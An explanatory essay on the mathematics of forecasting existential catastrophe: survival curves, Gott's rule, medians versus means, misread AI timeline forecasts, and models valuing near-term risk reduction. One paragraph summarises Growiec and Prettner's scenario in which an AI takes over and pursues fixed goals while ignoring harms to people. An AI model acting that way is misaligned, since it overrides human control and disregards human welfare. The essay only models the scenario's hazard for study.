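Gott's estimate of humanity's lifespan, which Sagan discussed, leads to a formula of the same form as curve B. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He saw no reason to think his visit came at a special time, so he assumed a 50% chance that the visit was in the middle half of the Wall's history. In that case, the Wall's future would be between a third and three times as long as its past. He therefore predicted, with 50% confidence, that it would stand for another two years and eight months to 24 years. The Wall came down twenty years after his visit.

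In general, Gott's rule gives something a 1/(1 + t/age) chance of surviving another t years. Curve B shows this chance for something 500 years old. Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be 200,000 years old and was 95% confident that it would last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. By his rule, the risk of extinction is 0.05% in the next century and 0.5% in the next thousand years.

The Lindy effect is the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it after an anecdote about comedians' careers, and the writer Nassim Taleb later applied it to books, suggesting that one in print for forty years could expect another forty. Ord points out that people use the name for two incompatible rules. If the median remaining life always equals the present age, the chance of survival eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does under Gott's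 rule. If the mean remaining life equals the age, it falls in proportion to 1/t². Either power law can arise from a constant hazard of unknown size, so the effect does not show that old things have become sturdier.

The answer also depends heavily on what one counts as humanity's age. Counting from 1945, when people first had nuclear weapons, gives an age of 81 years. Gott's rule then gives a 55% risk over the next century, about a thousand times higher than when counting from the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

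Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, warns against choosing a recent landmark like this after the fact, because there is always one to choose. He counts people instead of years, as in the "doomsday argument", which holds that we should be surprised to find ourselves among the very first people who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and about 140 million more are born each year. At that rate, the chance of surviving t years is roughly 1/(1 + 0.0014t). This is close to curve B and gives a risk of about 58% over a thousand years. Simpson himself estimates a 13% chance that humanity will not survive this century.

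His forecast is much gloomier than Gott's because births are concentrated in recent history. At today's rate, all the births so far would have taken only about 700 years. The argument limits the number of future people rather than years, so the risk per year would fall if people lived longer and had fewer children.

A common reply to the doomsday argument is that anyone is more likely to exist if there are many people, and that this offsets the improbability of being born early. Simpson answers that many small civilisations could contain as many people as one huge one, and that someone who is roughly the 100 billionth person born in their civilisation is more likely to belong to a small one. Even if he is right, his forecast uses no information about humanity except the number of births.

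The main objection to reasoning from age is that people usually know much more than a thing's age. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, imagines arriving at a stranger's fiftieth birthday party. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Nobody would accept those odds, because everyone knows roughly how long people live. In another of his examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and wakes to find that 20 have passed. The prisoner has exactly ten minutes left, but Gott's rule gives only a two-thirds chance of at least ten more.

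Caves also argues that a thing's age rules out only total lifespans shorter than that age, so a forecaster needs other information to say how likely the longer ones are. Gott defended his rule by assuming that no timescale is more likely than another. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar object, but people know a good deal about humanity. For example, it has had nuclear weapons for only 81 of its 200,000 years, so it survived most of that time under different conditions. Age can suggest a starting estimate, but evidence about particular dangers should be able to change it a great deal.

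### Hazards that rise

Ord's averaging argument also applies to some hazards that rise over time. If the hazard is known to start at zero and rise in proportion to time, with a total risk of 1 in 6 over the first century, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 1 in 83 million. But if the forecaster doesn't know how steeply the hazard rises, and spreads their guesses as in curve B, the chance is about 1 in 21. The expected hazard then rises for roughly 220 years and falls afterwards, even though the actual hazard keeps rising however steep the increase turns out to be.

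The expected hazard does not fall in this way if the true hazard grows exponentially. Applying the same uncertainty to curve D raises the chance of surviving a thousand years from practically zero to about 0.5%, but the chance of survival still halves with each further century. Catastrophe removes the worlds where the hazard rises steeply, but the hazard in the remaining worlds grows fast enough to offset their removal.

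Exponential growth is plausible if the danger comes from the number of people or organisations able to cause a catastrophe. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gives an example in which a civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years if that number stays constant. If the number grows by 1% a year, the figure drops to about 190 years. Curve D grows somewhat more slowly, at about 0.7% a year. The paper marks its results as doubtful once the number has grown a millionfold, which would take about 1,400 years at 1%.

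Growiec and Prettner model a slower rise that might follow an AI takeover. In this scenario, the AI has fixed goals and ignores the harmful side effects of economic growth, such as pollution or people's loss of purpose. They consider two formulas for the hazard. With C as consumption, measured in multiples of the amount people need to survive, the unbounded one is

hazard = ε × log C

where ε sets how strongly consumption raises the hazard. Since the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises in a straight line, the hazard increases by the same amount each year. Extinction is eventually certain, and if consumption starts at the subsistence level, quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected lifespan.

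Their other formula has a ceiling, m:

hazard = m × (1 − e^(−ζ(C − 1)))

where ζ sets how quickly the hazard approaches the ceiling. With their value of 0.00005 and growth of 30% a year, an economy starting at subsistence would reach 63% of the ceiling in about 33 years and nearly all of it within 40. After that, the hazard is practically constant, as in curve A.

A ceiling on the annual hazard keeps long-run risk low only if the ceiling itself is low. If the hazard in curve A doubled after the first century and then stayed level, the thousand-year risk would rise from 84% to 97%. With a constant hazard of 0.009% a year, the thousand-year risk would be about 9%. Under one of Growiec and Prettner's central sets of assumptions, 0.009% a year is roughly the highest ceiling their planner would accept in exchange for 30% growth.

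### How much the chosen shape matters

The thousand-year risk in the first table runs from 31% to almost 100%, even though all the curves start from the same estimate. Here are the results for the same shapes with lower risks in the first century, based roughly on the medians from the 2022 tournament:

| Risk in the first century | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 84% | 67% | 31% | almost 100% |
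| 6% | 46% | 39% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 2% | almost 100% |

If the first century's risk is only 1%, it hardly matters whether the constant hazard is known or unknown. Humanity survives for a thousand years in most of the possible worlds, so survival is weak evidence about which one it is in. But it still matters a great deal whether the hazard rises. A superforecaster who is sure that this century's risk is 1% but thinks the hazard might double every century can't conclude that the next thousand years are safe.

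A preprint by Sepulveda-Jimenez tests this dependence more formally by estimating the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years. It has a single author and does not appear to have been peer reviewed, so its exact figures may be unreliable. It compares a time-of-perils model with two others. In one, civilisation moves at random between several states until one of the competing risks destroys it. In the other, the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop.

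Sepulveda-Jimenez uses Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bound to set the natural risk and fits the models to the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median estimates of collapse within a thousand years still range from about 1% to about 49%. The difference between models is larger than the uncertainty within any one of them. The 1% comes from a case labelled "post-alignment", which presumably assumes that AI has been made safe, so part of the range may reflect that assumption.

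Another reason the forecasts constrain the models only weakly is that participants in the tournament forecast extinction, while the models predict collapse, and nobody knows how the two probabilities are related. When Sepulveda-Jimenez allows for this uncertainty, the forecasts barely change the models' initial estimates. The preprint concludes that any single figure for such a long period mainly reflects the modeller's choice of structure.

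Someone who can't choose between the curves can average them, as curve B does with possible hazards. If A, B, C and D are equally likely, the thousand-year risk is about 70%. Curve C accounts for 58% of the 30% chance of survival, and D for practically none of it. By ten thousand years, C accounts for about 94% of the chance of survival. A forecast for the distant future therefore depends mostly on how likely one thinks a very low later hazard is, and much less on which of the other curves one prefers.

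## Reading the median, the mean and the yearly risk

People usually quote a single number from a survival curve, such as a median date or a most likely year. Curves A to D from the previous section all give a 1 in 6 risk over the next hundred years, but their median dates range from about two centuries to more than three hundred thousand years away.

### How to find each number

As before, S(t) is the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe for t years. N is the chance that the catastrophe never comes, which is the level at which S(t) flattens out.

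- The yearly hazard in the year after t is 1 − S(t + 1)/S(t).
- The peak year is the one in which the curve falls furthest, so that S(t) − S(t + 1) is largest.
- The median date is the t at which S(t) = 1/2, if the curve falls that far.
- The conditional median is the date by which half of the total risk has come. The total risk is 1 − N, so this is the t at which S(t) = (1 + N)/2.
- The mean date is the area under the curve, ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt.

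The rule for the mean works because each future year adds one year to humanity's lifespan if humanity survives to live it, which has probability S(t). Adding up these probabilities gives the mean lifespan. If N is above zero, the curve never falls below N, so the area under it, and therefore the mean, is infinite.

On curve A, the chance of survival is one half when (5/6)^(t/100) = 1/2, which gives t = 100 × ln(1/2)/ln(5/6), or about 380 years. On curve B, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.002t), which falls to one half after 500 years. On curve C, the chance is 69.4% after the two dangerous centuries, and at a risk of 0.01% per century it takes about 3,285 more centuries to fall to 50%. On curve D, the chance falls to one half when 2^(t/100) reaches about 4.8, which takes 226 years.

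| Curve | Median | Mean | Peak year | Hazard next year | Hazard in 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant and known | 380 years | 548 years | now | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| B: constant but unknown | 500 years | infinite | now | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| C: high for two centuries, then low | 329,000 years | 695,000 years | now | 0.18% | 0.0001% |
| D: doubling every century | 226 years | 225 years | 246 years away | 0.13% | 4.0% |

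All four curves eventually fall to zero, so N is zero and the conditional median equals the median. The two differ if we count only catastrophes before a deadline and replace N with the chance of surviving until then. Among catastrophes in the next thousand years, the median is 298 years away on curve A, 250 on B, 91 on C and 226 on D. Curve C has the earliest of these medians, although its median without a deadline is the latest of the four.

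The median on curve C falls in a very safe period. A catastrophe is about 3,600 times as likely next year as in the median year. The median is so late because humanity probably survives the two dangerous centuries, and the cumulative risk then grows extremely slowly.

On curve D, the hazard rises so steeply that the peak year comes after the median and the mean. By then, a catastrophe has more likely than not already happened, but the hazard has risen enough to make up for the lower chance that humanity has survived that long.

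#### An infinite mean

Curve B's infinite mean is less hopeful than it sounds, because the mean grows without limit but very slowly as humanity's natural end moves further away. If that end comes after a million years, the area under the curve up to that point is about 3,800 years. If it comes after a billion years, the area is still only about 7,250 years. Curve C's mean is finite but far larger than either figure.

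*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (Balbi and Grimaldi, 2024) uses lifespans of this kind to study how long detectable signs of alien technology might last. It assumes that the probability of a lifespan L is proportional to L^(−α). If L has no upper limit, a median exists whenever α is above 1, but the mean is finite only when α is above 2. Far into the future, curve B behaves like the borderline case, α = 2.

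With Balbi and Grimaldi's limits of one year and a billion years, and α at 1.5, the median lifespan is about 4 years and the mean is about 31,600 years. Both are correct, but almost nothing in such a population lasts close to the mean. Balbi and Grimaldi warn that the average may not describe lifespans spread this widely.

### When the total is close to one half

The median can also change enormously after a small change in the forecast. Suppose that humanity faces two dangerous centuries and then a hazard of 0.01% per century, as on curve C, but with different risks in the dangerous period:

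| Hazard in each dangerous century | Risk over both | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 247,000 years | 640,000 years |
| 25% | 44% | 118,000 years | 563,000 years |
| 29% | 49.6% | 8,400 years | 504,000 years |
| 30% | 51% | 194 years | 490,000 years |

Raising the hazard from 20% to 30% makes the median almost 247,000 years earlier. Even going from 29% to 30%, a difference most forecasters could not reliably detect, moves it by over 8,000 years. The mean falls by only about a quarter across the table, because it depends mainly on the chance of getting through the dangerous period, which falls from 64% to 49%.

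The jump happens because the curve is almost flat when it crosses 50%. At 0.01% per century, the chance of survival takes about 20,000 years to fall from 50% to 49%, so an error of one percentage point in the early risk can shift the median by that much. On curve A, the same error would shift it by about 11 years.

But the mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on the later hazard, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of two. If that hazard were 0.02% per century, each mean in the table would roughly halve, although the danger over the next two centuries would be the same. The median in the 30% row would stay at 194 years, since it falls before the later period begins.

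The date by which the cumulative risk reaches one quarter is more stable here. It is 129 years away if the dangerous hazard is 20% and 81 years away if it is 30%. A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* suggests quoting the dates at which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. This works well for most forecasts, but the probability of existential catastrophe may never reach some of those levels. The cumulative risk at a few fixed dates can always be given, together with the chance of "never".

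Ord puts the risk at 1 in 6 over the next century and about 1 in 2 in total, which is right at the threshold for having a median date. With a total of 51%, the median could be thousands of years away, and with 49% there is none. His conditional median is easier to estimate. If the total is exactly one half, it is the date when the cumulative risk reaches 25%. That is about 158 years away if the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century until then, and about 1,150 years away if it drops to 1% per century after the first.

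### When catastrophe may never come

If humanity will probably avoid catastrophe, there is no median date, but the conditional median can still be very early. In the earlier invented example of risk from AI, the total risk was 10.7%, of which 6 percentage points fell in the first decade. If the risk is spread evenly within each decade and nothing else threatens humanity, half of the total, 5.35 points, falls within about nine years. The conditional median is therefore about nine years away, even though humanity has an 89% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

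Halving every failure chance in that example, or dividing each by a thousand, would leave the conditional median at nine years. A conditional median describes only how the risk is spread over time, so it should be reported with the total risk.

A forecast shows how easily the two can differ. In Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), forecasters give a date for a catastrophe, assuming one happens. When 161 people had answered, the median was May 2036, with a quarter of the probability before July 2029 and a quarter after December 2050. With 164 forecasters, the estimate was October 2036.

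The Metaculus date of 2036 doesn't show how likely a disaster is. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on LessWrong, reports forecasts of that likelihood. The median forecaster gave a 33% chance that at least a tenth of the world's population would be lost within five years, from any cause. For the chance that AI would be the cause of such a disaster, the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

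Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 5% to 25% that AI causes a catastrophe on this scale. If the 2036 date is right, half of that risk, or about 2.5% to 12%, comes before then. These figures are rough because they combine answers to separate questions. An existential catastrophe would be less likely, since humanity could recover from most disasters that kill a tenth of people.

#### Which median a speaker means

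In forecasts of when AI will arrive, "the median" usually has no condition attached. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines it as the time by which there is a 50% chance that AI has reached the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 date for AGI is an exception, because it is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

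An early median date for existential catastrophe is usually conditional on a catastrophe happening, since most published estimates put the risk well below one half. The quickest way to check is to ask the forecaster how likely a catastrophe is by that date. If the answer is about half, the median is unconditional, but if it is about 5%, the median is conditional and the forecaster probably puts the total risk at about 10%.

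A median can also be taken across forecasters instead of dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, so about half of the experts gave a lower probability and half a higher one. A probability that low doesn't imply a median extinction date this century.

### Common misreadings

#### A late median and a low present risk

If the hazard is constant, a late median means a low present risk. A reader who assumed a constant hazard and saw a median of 329,000 years would calculate a risk of about 0.02% this century. On curve C the risk this century is 1 in 6, almost 800 times higher. A distant date given without a separate figure for this century can therefore mislead, because readers cannot use it to tell curve C from a world that has always been safe.

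#### The peak year and the likely year

On curve A, a catastrophe is more likely next year than in any other single year, but the chance is only 0.18%. The average curve from the 2020 LessWrong thread peaks in 2040, but it gives less than a one in five chance of catastrophe by 2120. When people name a "most likely year" without saying how likely it is, they are often quoting this kind of peak.

The same thing happens with more confident forecasts. *Broad Timelines* (Ord 2026) describes Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance to a date after 2050. Ord thinks most people would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five. He adds that they treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining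 that nothing has happened.

Several newspapers made a related mistake with *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The year in its title was the forecasters' most likely year, but the AI Futures Project objects that the newspapers later compared it with new median forecasts and reported the gap as a delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. His most likely year, the peak of the curve that Ord describes, was only one year later than the scenario's. Some of the articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a model result based on Lifland's assumptions.

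*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists "consuming point estimates and discarding the error bars" among fourteen common errors. Ord's preferred short summary of AI timelines is "we don't know". That is better than giving a single year, but it leaves out useful information, such as the fact that Kokotajlo's distribution gives some years far more probability than others.

#### Averaging dates when some people say "never"

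An average of dates cannot include answers of "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) faced this problem in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* when they asked 170 people, mostly AI researchers, about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of such machines would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

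For the 50% level, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Müller and Bostrom explain that nobody could give a date much earlier than the others, because past dates were not an option, but a few people could give dates centuries later. These late answers raised the mean but hardly affected the median.

Both figures leave out the people who ticked "never". Only seven did so at the 50% level, but 28 did at the 90% level, where the mean was 2183. If all 170 people answered that question and the 28 had chosen the year 5000 instead, the mean would have been about 2647, more than four and a half centuries later, only because they expressed the same doubt differently.

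The median works better than the mean here because "never" can count as later than every date. If 28 of 170 people say "never", the median is still a date, although later than the median among those who gave one. If more than half say "never", there is no median date either. An average date is therefore suspect when it is reported without the number of people who said "never", especially for existential catastrophe, which many forecasters think will most likely never happen.

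The survey also required respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so even those who gave dates were forecasting only futures in which no catastrophe stopped AI research first.

#### Treating several people's medians as one forecast

Suppose one forecaster is sure the hazard is 1% a year and another is sure it is 0.01%. Their median dates are about 69 and 6,900 years away, which average to about 3,500 years. But averaging their chances of survival at each date, as curve B does with possible hazards, gives a median of about 340 years. The chance of surviving that long is about 3% under the first forecast and 97% under the second.

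Averaging median dates is even more misleading when some forecasters don't have one. In a group of ten, four people might put the total risk of catastrophe at 80%, with medians about twenty years away, while the other six put it at 5% and so have no median date. The average of the available medians would be about twenty years, but it would leave out the six. Averaging all ten forecasts gives a total risk of 35% and no median date. One sign of this mistake is a group date based on fewer people than the group contains. Another is a smooth curve drawn through the median answers to separate questions.

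Surveys of AI researchers have analysed their data in two ways. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) points out that Müller and Bostrom asked each person for dates at several probability levels but analysed the answers only with descriptive statistics. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) fits a complete probability curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves, and reads the median from the average.

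That method is sounder, but the fitted curves are gamma distributions, which always rise to 100% in the end, so they cannot represent the view that the event may never happen. This may matter little for human-level AI, which most researchers expect eventually. In a survey about existential catastrophe, it would hide one of the main disagreements, which is whether the catastrophe will ever happen.

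A pooled median can also move a long way by chance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports that the year by which a panel of researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076 between two surveys. The panel was so small that this shift was not statistically significant.

It is a similar mistake to set every uncertain input in a model to its median and treat the output as the median date. The AI Futures Project lists this result separately from the median of its simulations because the two sometimes differ considerably. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps in sequence, each with a constant yearly chance of happening and a median wait of ten years. Adding the two medians gives twenty years, but the true median is about 24, because a long wait at either step can delay the catastrophe by far more than a short wait can bring it forward.

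## Working out what a cut in near-term risk is worth

The shape of the survival curve also affects how much people gain by reducing the risk now. A treaty that prevents a nuclear war in 2060 saves the people alive then, but people will be alive in the year 5000 only if humanity also avoids every other catastrophe in between. The value of reducing near-term risk therefore depends partly on dangers that the reduction doesn't affect.

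### If the hazard never falls

The constant-hazard "Simple Model" in *High risk, low reward* also gives each century that humanity survives a value v. It assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value follows it. If the hazard is r per century, the expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the hazard is 20% per century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

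Now suppose a programme cuts this century's hazard by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. It adds fr to humanity's chance of surviving this century. If humanity does survive, it gains v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. The programme is therefore worth

fr × v/r = fv

Cutting the hazard by a given fraction is worth the same whether the hazard is high or low. If the hazard is 20%, cutting it by a tenth gives a 2% chance of saving a future worth five centuries. If the hazard is 2%, cutting it by a tenth gives a 0.2% chance of saving a future worth fifty centuries. Both cuts are worth 0.1v.

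A high hazard makes it more likely that the programme will save humanity this century. But if the hazard stays high, the same danger returns in each later century, so humanity probably won't survive long. These two effects cancel exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, because it guarantees humanity one more century, after which the risk is the same as before.

Thorstad directs this result at people who think existential risk is very high and conclude that reducing it has astronomical value. In his example, cutting this century's risk by one trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century. If a century contains ten billion lives, that is about a hundredth of a life. Lifting several people out of poverty could easily do more good.

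Pessimism makes the case for the programme even weaker if the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, where r is the hazard. This is 0.05v when the hazard is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

The cut is worth more if later centuries are more valuable than this one, for example because more people live in them or live better. Thorstad first lets value grow in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first. A 10% cut in this century's hazard is then worth 0.5v if the hazard is 20%, and 50v if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v at the higher hazard and 49,950v at the lower. Growth raises the value of the cut in every case, but far more when the hazard is low, because the most valuable centuries come late and a high hazard makes humanity unlikely to reach them.

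### If the danger lasts a few centuries

The result changes much more if humanity is in an acute window. Let the hazard be r for N centuries, including this one, and r_l in every century after that. Once humanity has left the window, its future is worth

V_safe = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

The programme still adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N − 1). Multiplying these by the value of a safe future gives the main term:

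r(1 − r)^(N − 1) × f × V_safe

A smaller term, fv[1 − (1 − r)^N], adds the value of the dangerous centuries themselves. It never exceeds fv, the value of the whole programme in the Simple Model.

Take a 20% hazard for two centuries, followed by 0.1% per century. A 10% cut adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the next one, so its chance of reaching safety rises by 1.6 points. A safe future is worth 999v, and 1.6% of that is about 16v. (The prose of Thorstad's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for this case, but the draft's own formula and table both give 16.)

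Here are more of his results for a 10% cut in a 20% hazard:

| Later hazard per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the hazard afterwards barely affects the value of cutting near-term risk, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long. If the period is short, a tenfold fall in the later hazard raises that value about tenfold.

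Thorstad shows why the length of a dangerous period matters with the example of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, they have a 64% chance of getting through it and living a long life afterwards, so they should try hard to survive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents the paper as a case for optimism. In this model, though, it matters which hazard one is optimistic about. If the danger lasts two centuries and the hazard afterwards is 0.01% per century, cutting this century's hazard by a tenth is worth about 20v when that hazard is 2% and 160v when it is 20%. A pessimist about the present then has more reason to act. If the danger lasts fifty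 centuries, the same cut is worth about 7.5v with a 2% hazard and only 0.1v with a 20% hazard.

The main term rises with the hazard r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. For a two-century window, this turning point is 50% per century, well above most estimates of the present risk. Pessimism about the present therefore weakens the case for action mainly when people also expect the danger to last a long time.

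This holds for proportional cuts. Suppose instead that a programme removes one percentage point from this century's hazard, over a two-century window in which the hazard is otherwise the same in both centuries. The cut is worth 98v if the hazard is 2% and 80v if it is 20%. A high hazard then makes the programme slightly less valuable, because humanity is less likely to survive the second century. Which comparison is fairer depends on whether a large risk is easier to reduce by a point than a small one.

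### Not knowing how long the danger lasts

Few people can be certain that the hazard will stay high forever. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a constant 20% hazard, and a 10% chance to a hazard that stays at 20% for two centuries and then falls to 0.01%. The second possibility contributes 10% of 160v, or 16v, to the value of a 10% cut, while the first contributes only 0.09v. This person should therefore value the cut at about 16v, rather than the 0.1v it would be worth if the hazard were certain to stay at 20%.

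Even a 1% chance of the favourable case contributes 1.6v. Its contribution falls below the 0.1v that the cut is worth under constant risk only if its probability is below about 1 in 1,600. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) calls this reasoning "the nontrivial probability gambit" and describes it as the general argument that if there is even a 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high, then the expected stakes are high, however many credible models imply otherwise.

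The calculation works only if one finds the value of the cut under each possible later hazard and then averages those values. Averaging the hazards first gives about 18% per century and puts the value of the cut at only 0.11v. Weitzman's result about discount rates shows why this is a mistake. The value should likewise be calculated for each possible window length and then averaged. If windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 centuries are equally likely, and each is followed by a hazard of 0.01% per century, a 10% cut is worth about 54v on average. Almost 90% of that comes from the two shortest windows.

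But the 10% probability in the example needs to be justified. It is the probability of a window of only two centuries and a two-thousandfold fall in the hazard, and someone who finds the arguments for such a fall weak might choose 0.1% instead. That would still add 0.16v, which is more than the whole value of the cut under constant risk but only a hundredth of 16v. The reply from uncertainty therefore makes it hard to dismiss the acute window altogether, but it doesn't establish any particular value for the cut.

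### When the probabilities become tiny

Another objection to the reply is that it can make decisions depend on very small chances of enormous value. If the later risk is one in a million per century, as Shulman estimates, a safe future is worth about a million centuries, and even less likely hypotheses might imply still more value.

The model so far limits how much an unlikely hypothesis can add to the expected value of a cut in risk. If humanity stays on Earth for at most a billion years and no century is worth more than v, the future is worth at most ten million v. A 10% cut in a 20% hazard, with a two-century window, is then worth at most 160,000v. A hypothesis with a one-in-a-million chance of being true can therefore add no more than 0.16v. Such unlikely hypotheses can dominate the expected value only if the future might be far larger, for instance because people settle other stars.

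Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, works through both possibilities by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. Tarsney puts the increase at 2 in 100 trillion. This estimate is deliberately cautious, since it implies that the world's whole workforce would raise the chance by only one percentage point if it worked on nothing else for a thousand years.

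If the research saves humanity, the benefit lasts until some later event cancels it. Humanity might die out anyway, or another civilisation might have replaced it by then if it had died out earlier, so that saving it no longer makes a difference. Tarsney assumes that the yearly chance of such events is constant after the first thousand years. The model therefore allows for a window of acute risk that ends within those thousand years.

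Suppose first that humanity stays on Earth, where a year of civilisation is worth about six billion years of healthy life. Multiplying this by 2 in 100 trillion gives an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the benefit lasts. To match the 10,000 healthy years from the health programmes, the benefit must last about 83 million years on average, so the yearly chance of a cancelling event must be below about 1.2 in 100 million, or 1.2 in a million per century. Shulman's estimate would be only just low enough.

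The research looks much better if people settle other stars. In Tarsney's other model, settlement spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reports that the research then comes out ahead if the yearly chance of a cancelling event is below about 0.0135%, or 1.3% per century.

Thorstad thinks settlers would be slower. If they spent a thousand years developing each planet before moving on to a star about five light years away, settlement would spread at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the limit would drop to about 0.145% per century.

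Uncertainty about the inputs favours the research, sometimes by an absurd amount. In one of Thornley's examples, the settlement model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the yearly probability of a cancelling event is at most one in a million, and a one in a million chance that each star supports at least 10²⁵ lives at a time. On these assumptions, the research has over a hundred billion times the expected value of the health programmes.

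If the three conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is one in a trillion. The chance that they all hold and the $1 million prevents extinction is about 2 in 10²⁶. Many people doubt that a chance this small should determine what we do, even if multiplying it by the payoff gives a huge number.

One response is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. But Tarsney's research grant has only a 2 in 100 trillion chance of saving humanity under his cautious assumption, so a threshold of one in a billion would rule out the grant even if everyone agreed that survivors would be safe forever.

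Tarsney has proposed a more elaborate rule that lets people ignore small probabilities only under certain conditions. He thinks it would probably still require them to prioritise existential risk in a case like this one, but says other reasonable estimates could lead to the opposite conclusion.

The worry is weaker for large programmes. One that cut this century's hazard from 20% to 18% would have a 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts only two centuries and then drops to 0.01%, the programme has about a 1 in 600 chance of bringing about a long, safe future that would not otherwise have happened. Governments routinely act on chances of that size. A single donor contributes a tiny fraction of such a programme. Whether they should consider only their own contribution or the whole effort is a question about individual choice, separate from the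 value of the programme.

### Preventing a catastrophe or postponing it

So far, we have assumed that cutting this century's hazard leaves the next century's hazard unchanged. But an intervention might only postpone the catastrophe. Suppose again that the hazard is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% afterwards. A programme cuts this century's hazard to 18%, but any catastrophe it prevents happens in the next century instead. Humanity is now more likely to survive this century, but its chance of reaching safety is still 64%.

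The gain is 2% of one century's value, or 0.02v. If the programme had removed the danger permanently, the gain would have been 160v, which is 8,000 times as much. If it permanently removed only a tenth of the averted danger and postponed the rest, the gain would still be about 16v. In this case, nearly all of a programme's value comes from the risk it removes permanently.

A pause in research may postpone extinction risk more than it prevents it. In the model of extinction risk in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy assumes that humanity has to survive a dangerous period to reach a valuable new era, whose value doesn't depend on when it begins. Pausing science for a year delays the dangerous period by a year, but humanity still has to get through it. The delay reduces the total risk only if the new era might begin during the pause or if people use the year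 to prepare.

Whether delaying a risk also prevents some of it depends on what will end the dangerous period. If the period ends when people have developed good defences, delaying a dangerous technology while they work on them permanently removes some risk. If the technology is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and nobody uses the extra time, the delay gains little beyond the extra years.

### One century's risk or all future risk

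People can also easily overestimate how much a present action affects risk in later centuries. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that correcting three common errors greatly reduces the estimated value of existential risk work. One error is measuring changes in cumulative risk over a very long period, when people can mainly affect the risk in their own century or nearby ones.

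In the Simple Model, cutting the hazard r by a fraction f in every century is worth [f/(1 − f)] × v/r. If the hazard is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth about 0.56v, compared with 0.1v for the same cut in this century alone. If the hazard is 0.1%, the permanent cut is worth about 111v, but the cut in this century alone is still worth 0.1v. People who think the risk is low will therefore make a larger error if they confuse the two.

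The 2023 working paper applies this to an influential estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%, in a world that could support ten billion people for a million years. If biological catastrophe would otherwise have a 2% chance of ending humanity each century, their method gives a cost of about 12.5 cents per year of life saved.

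Thorstad points out that people who survive biological threats might still die from something else. If the total hazard from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to about $50 per year of life even if the programme lowers biological risk in every future century, and to about $250 if it lowers the risk only in this one. He uses $100 per year of life as a rough benchmark for the best global health programmes, so the biosecurity programme beats the benchmark if its effect lasts forever but not if it lasts one century.

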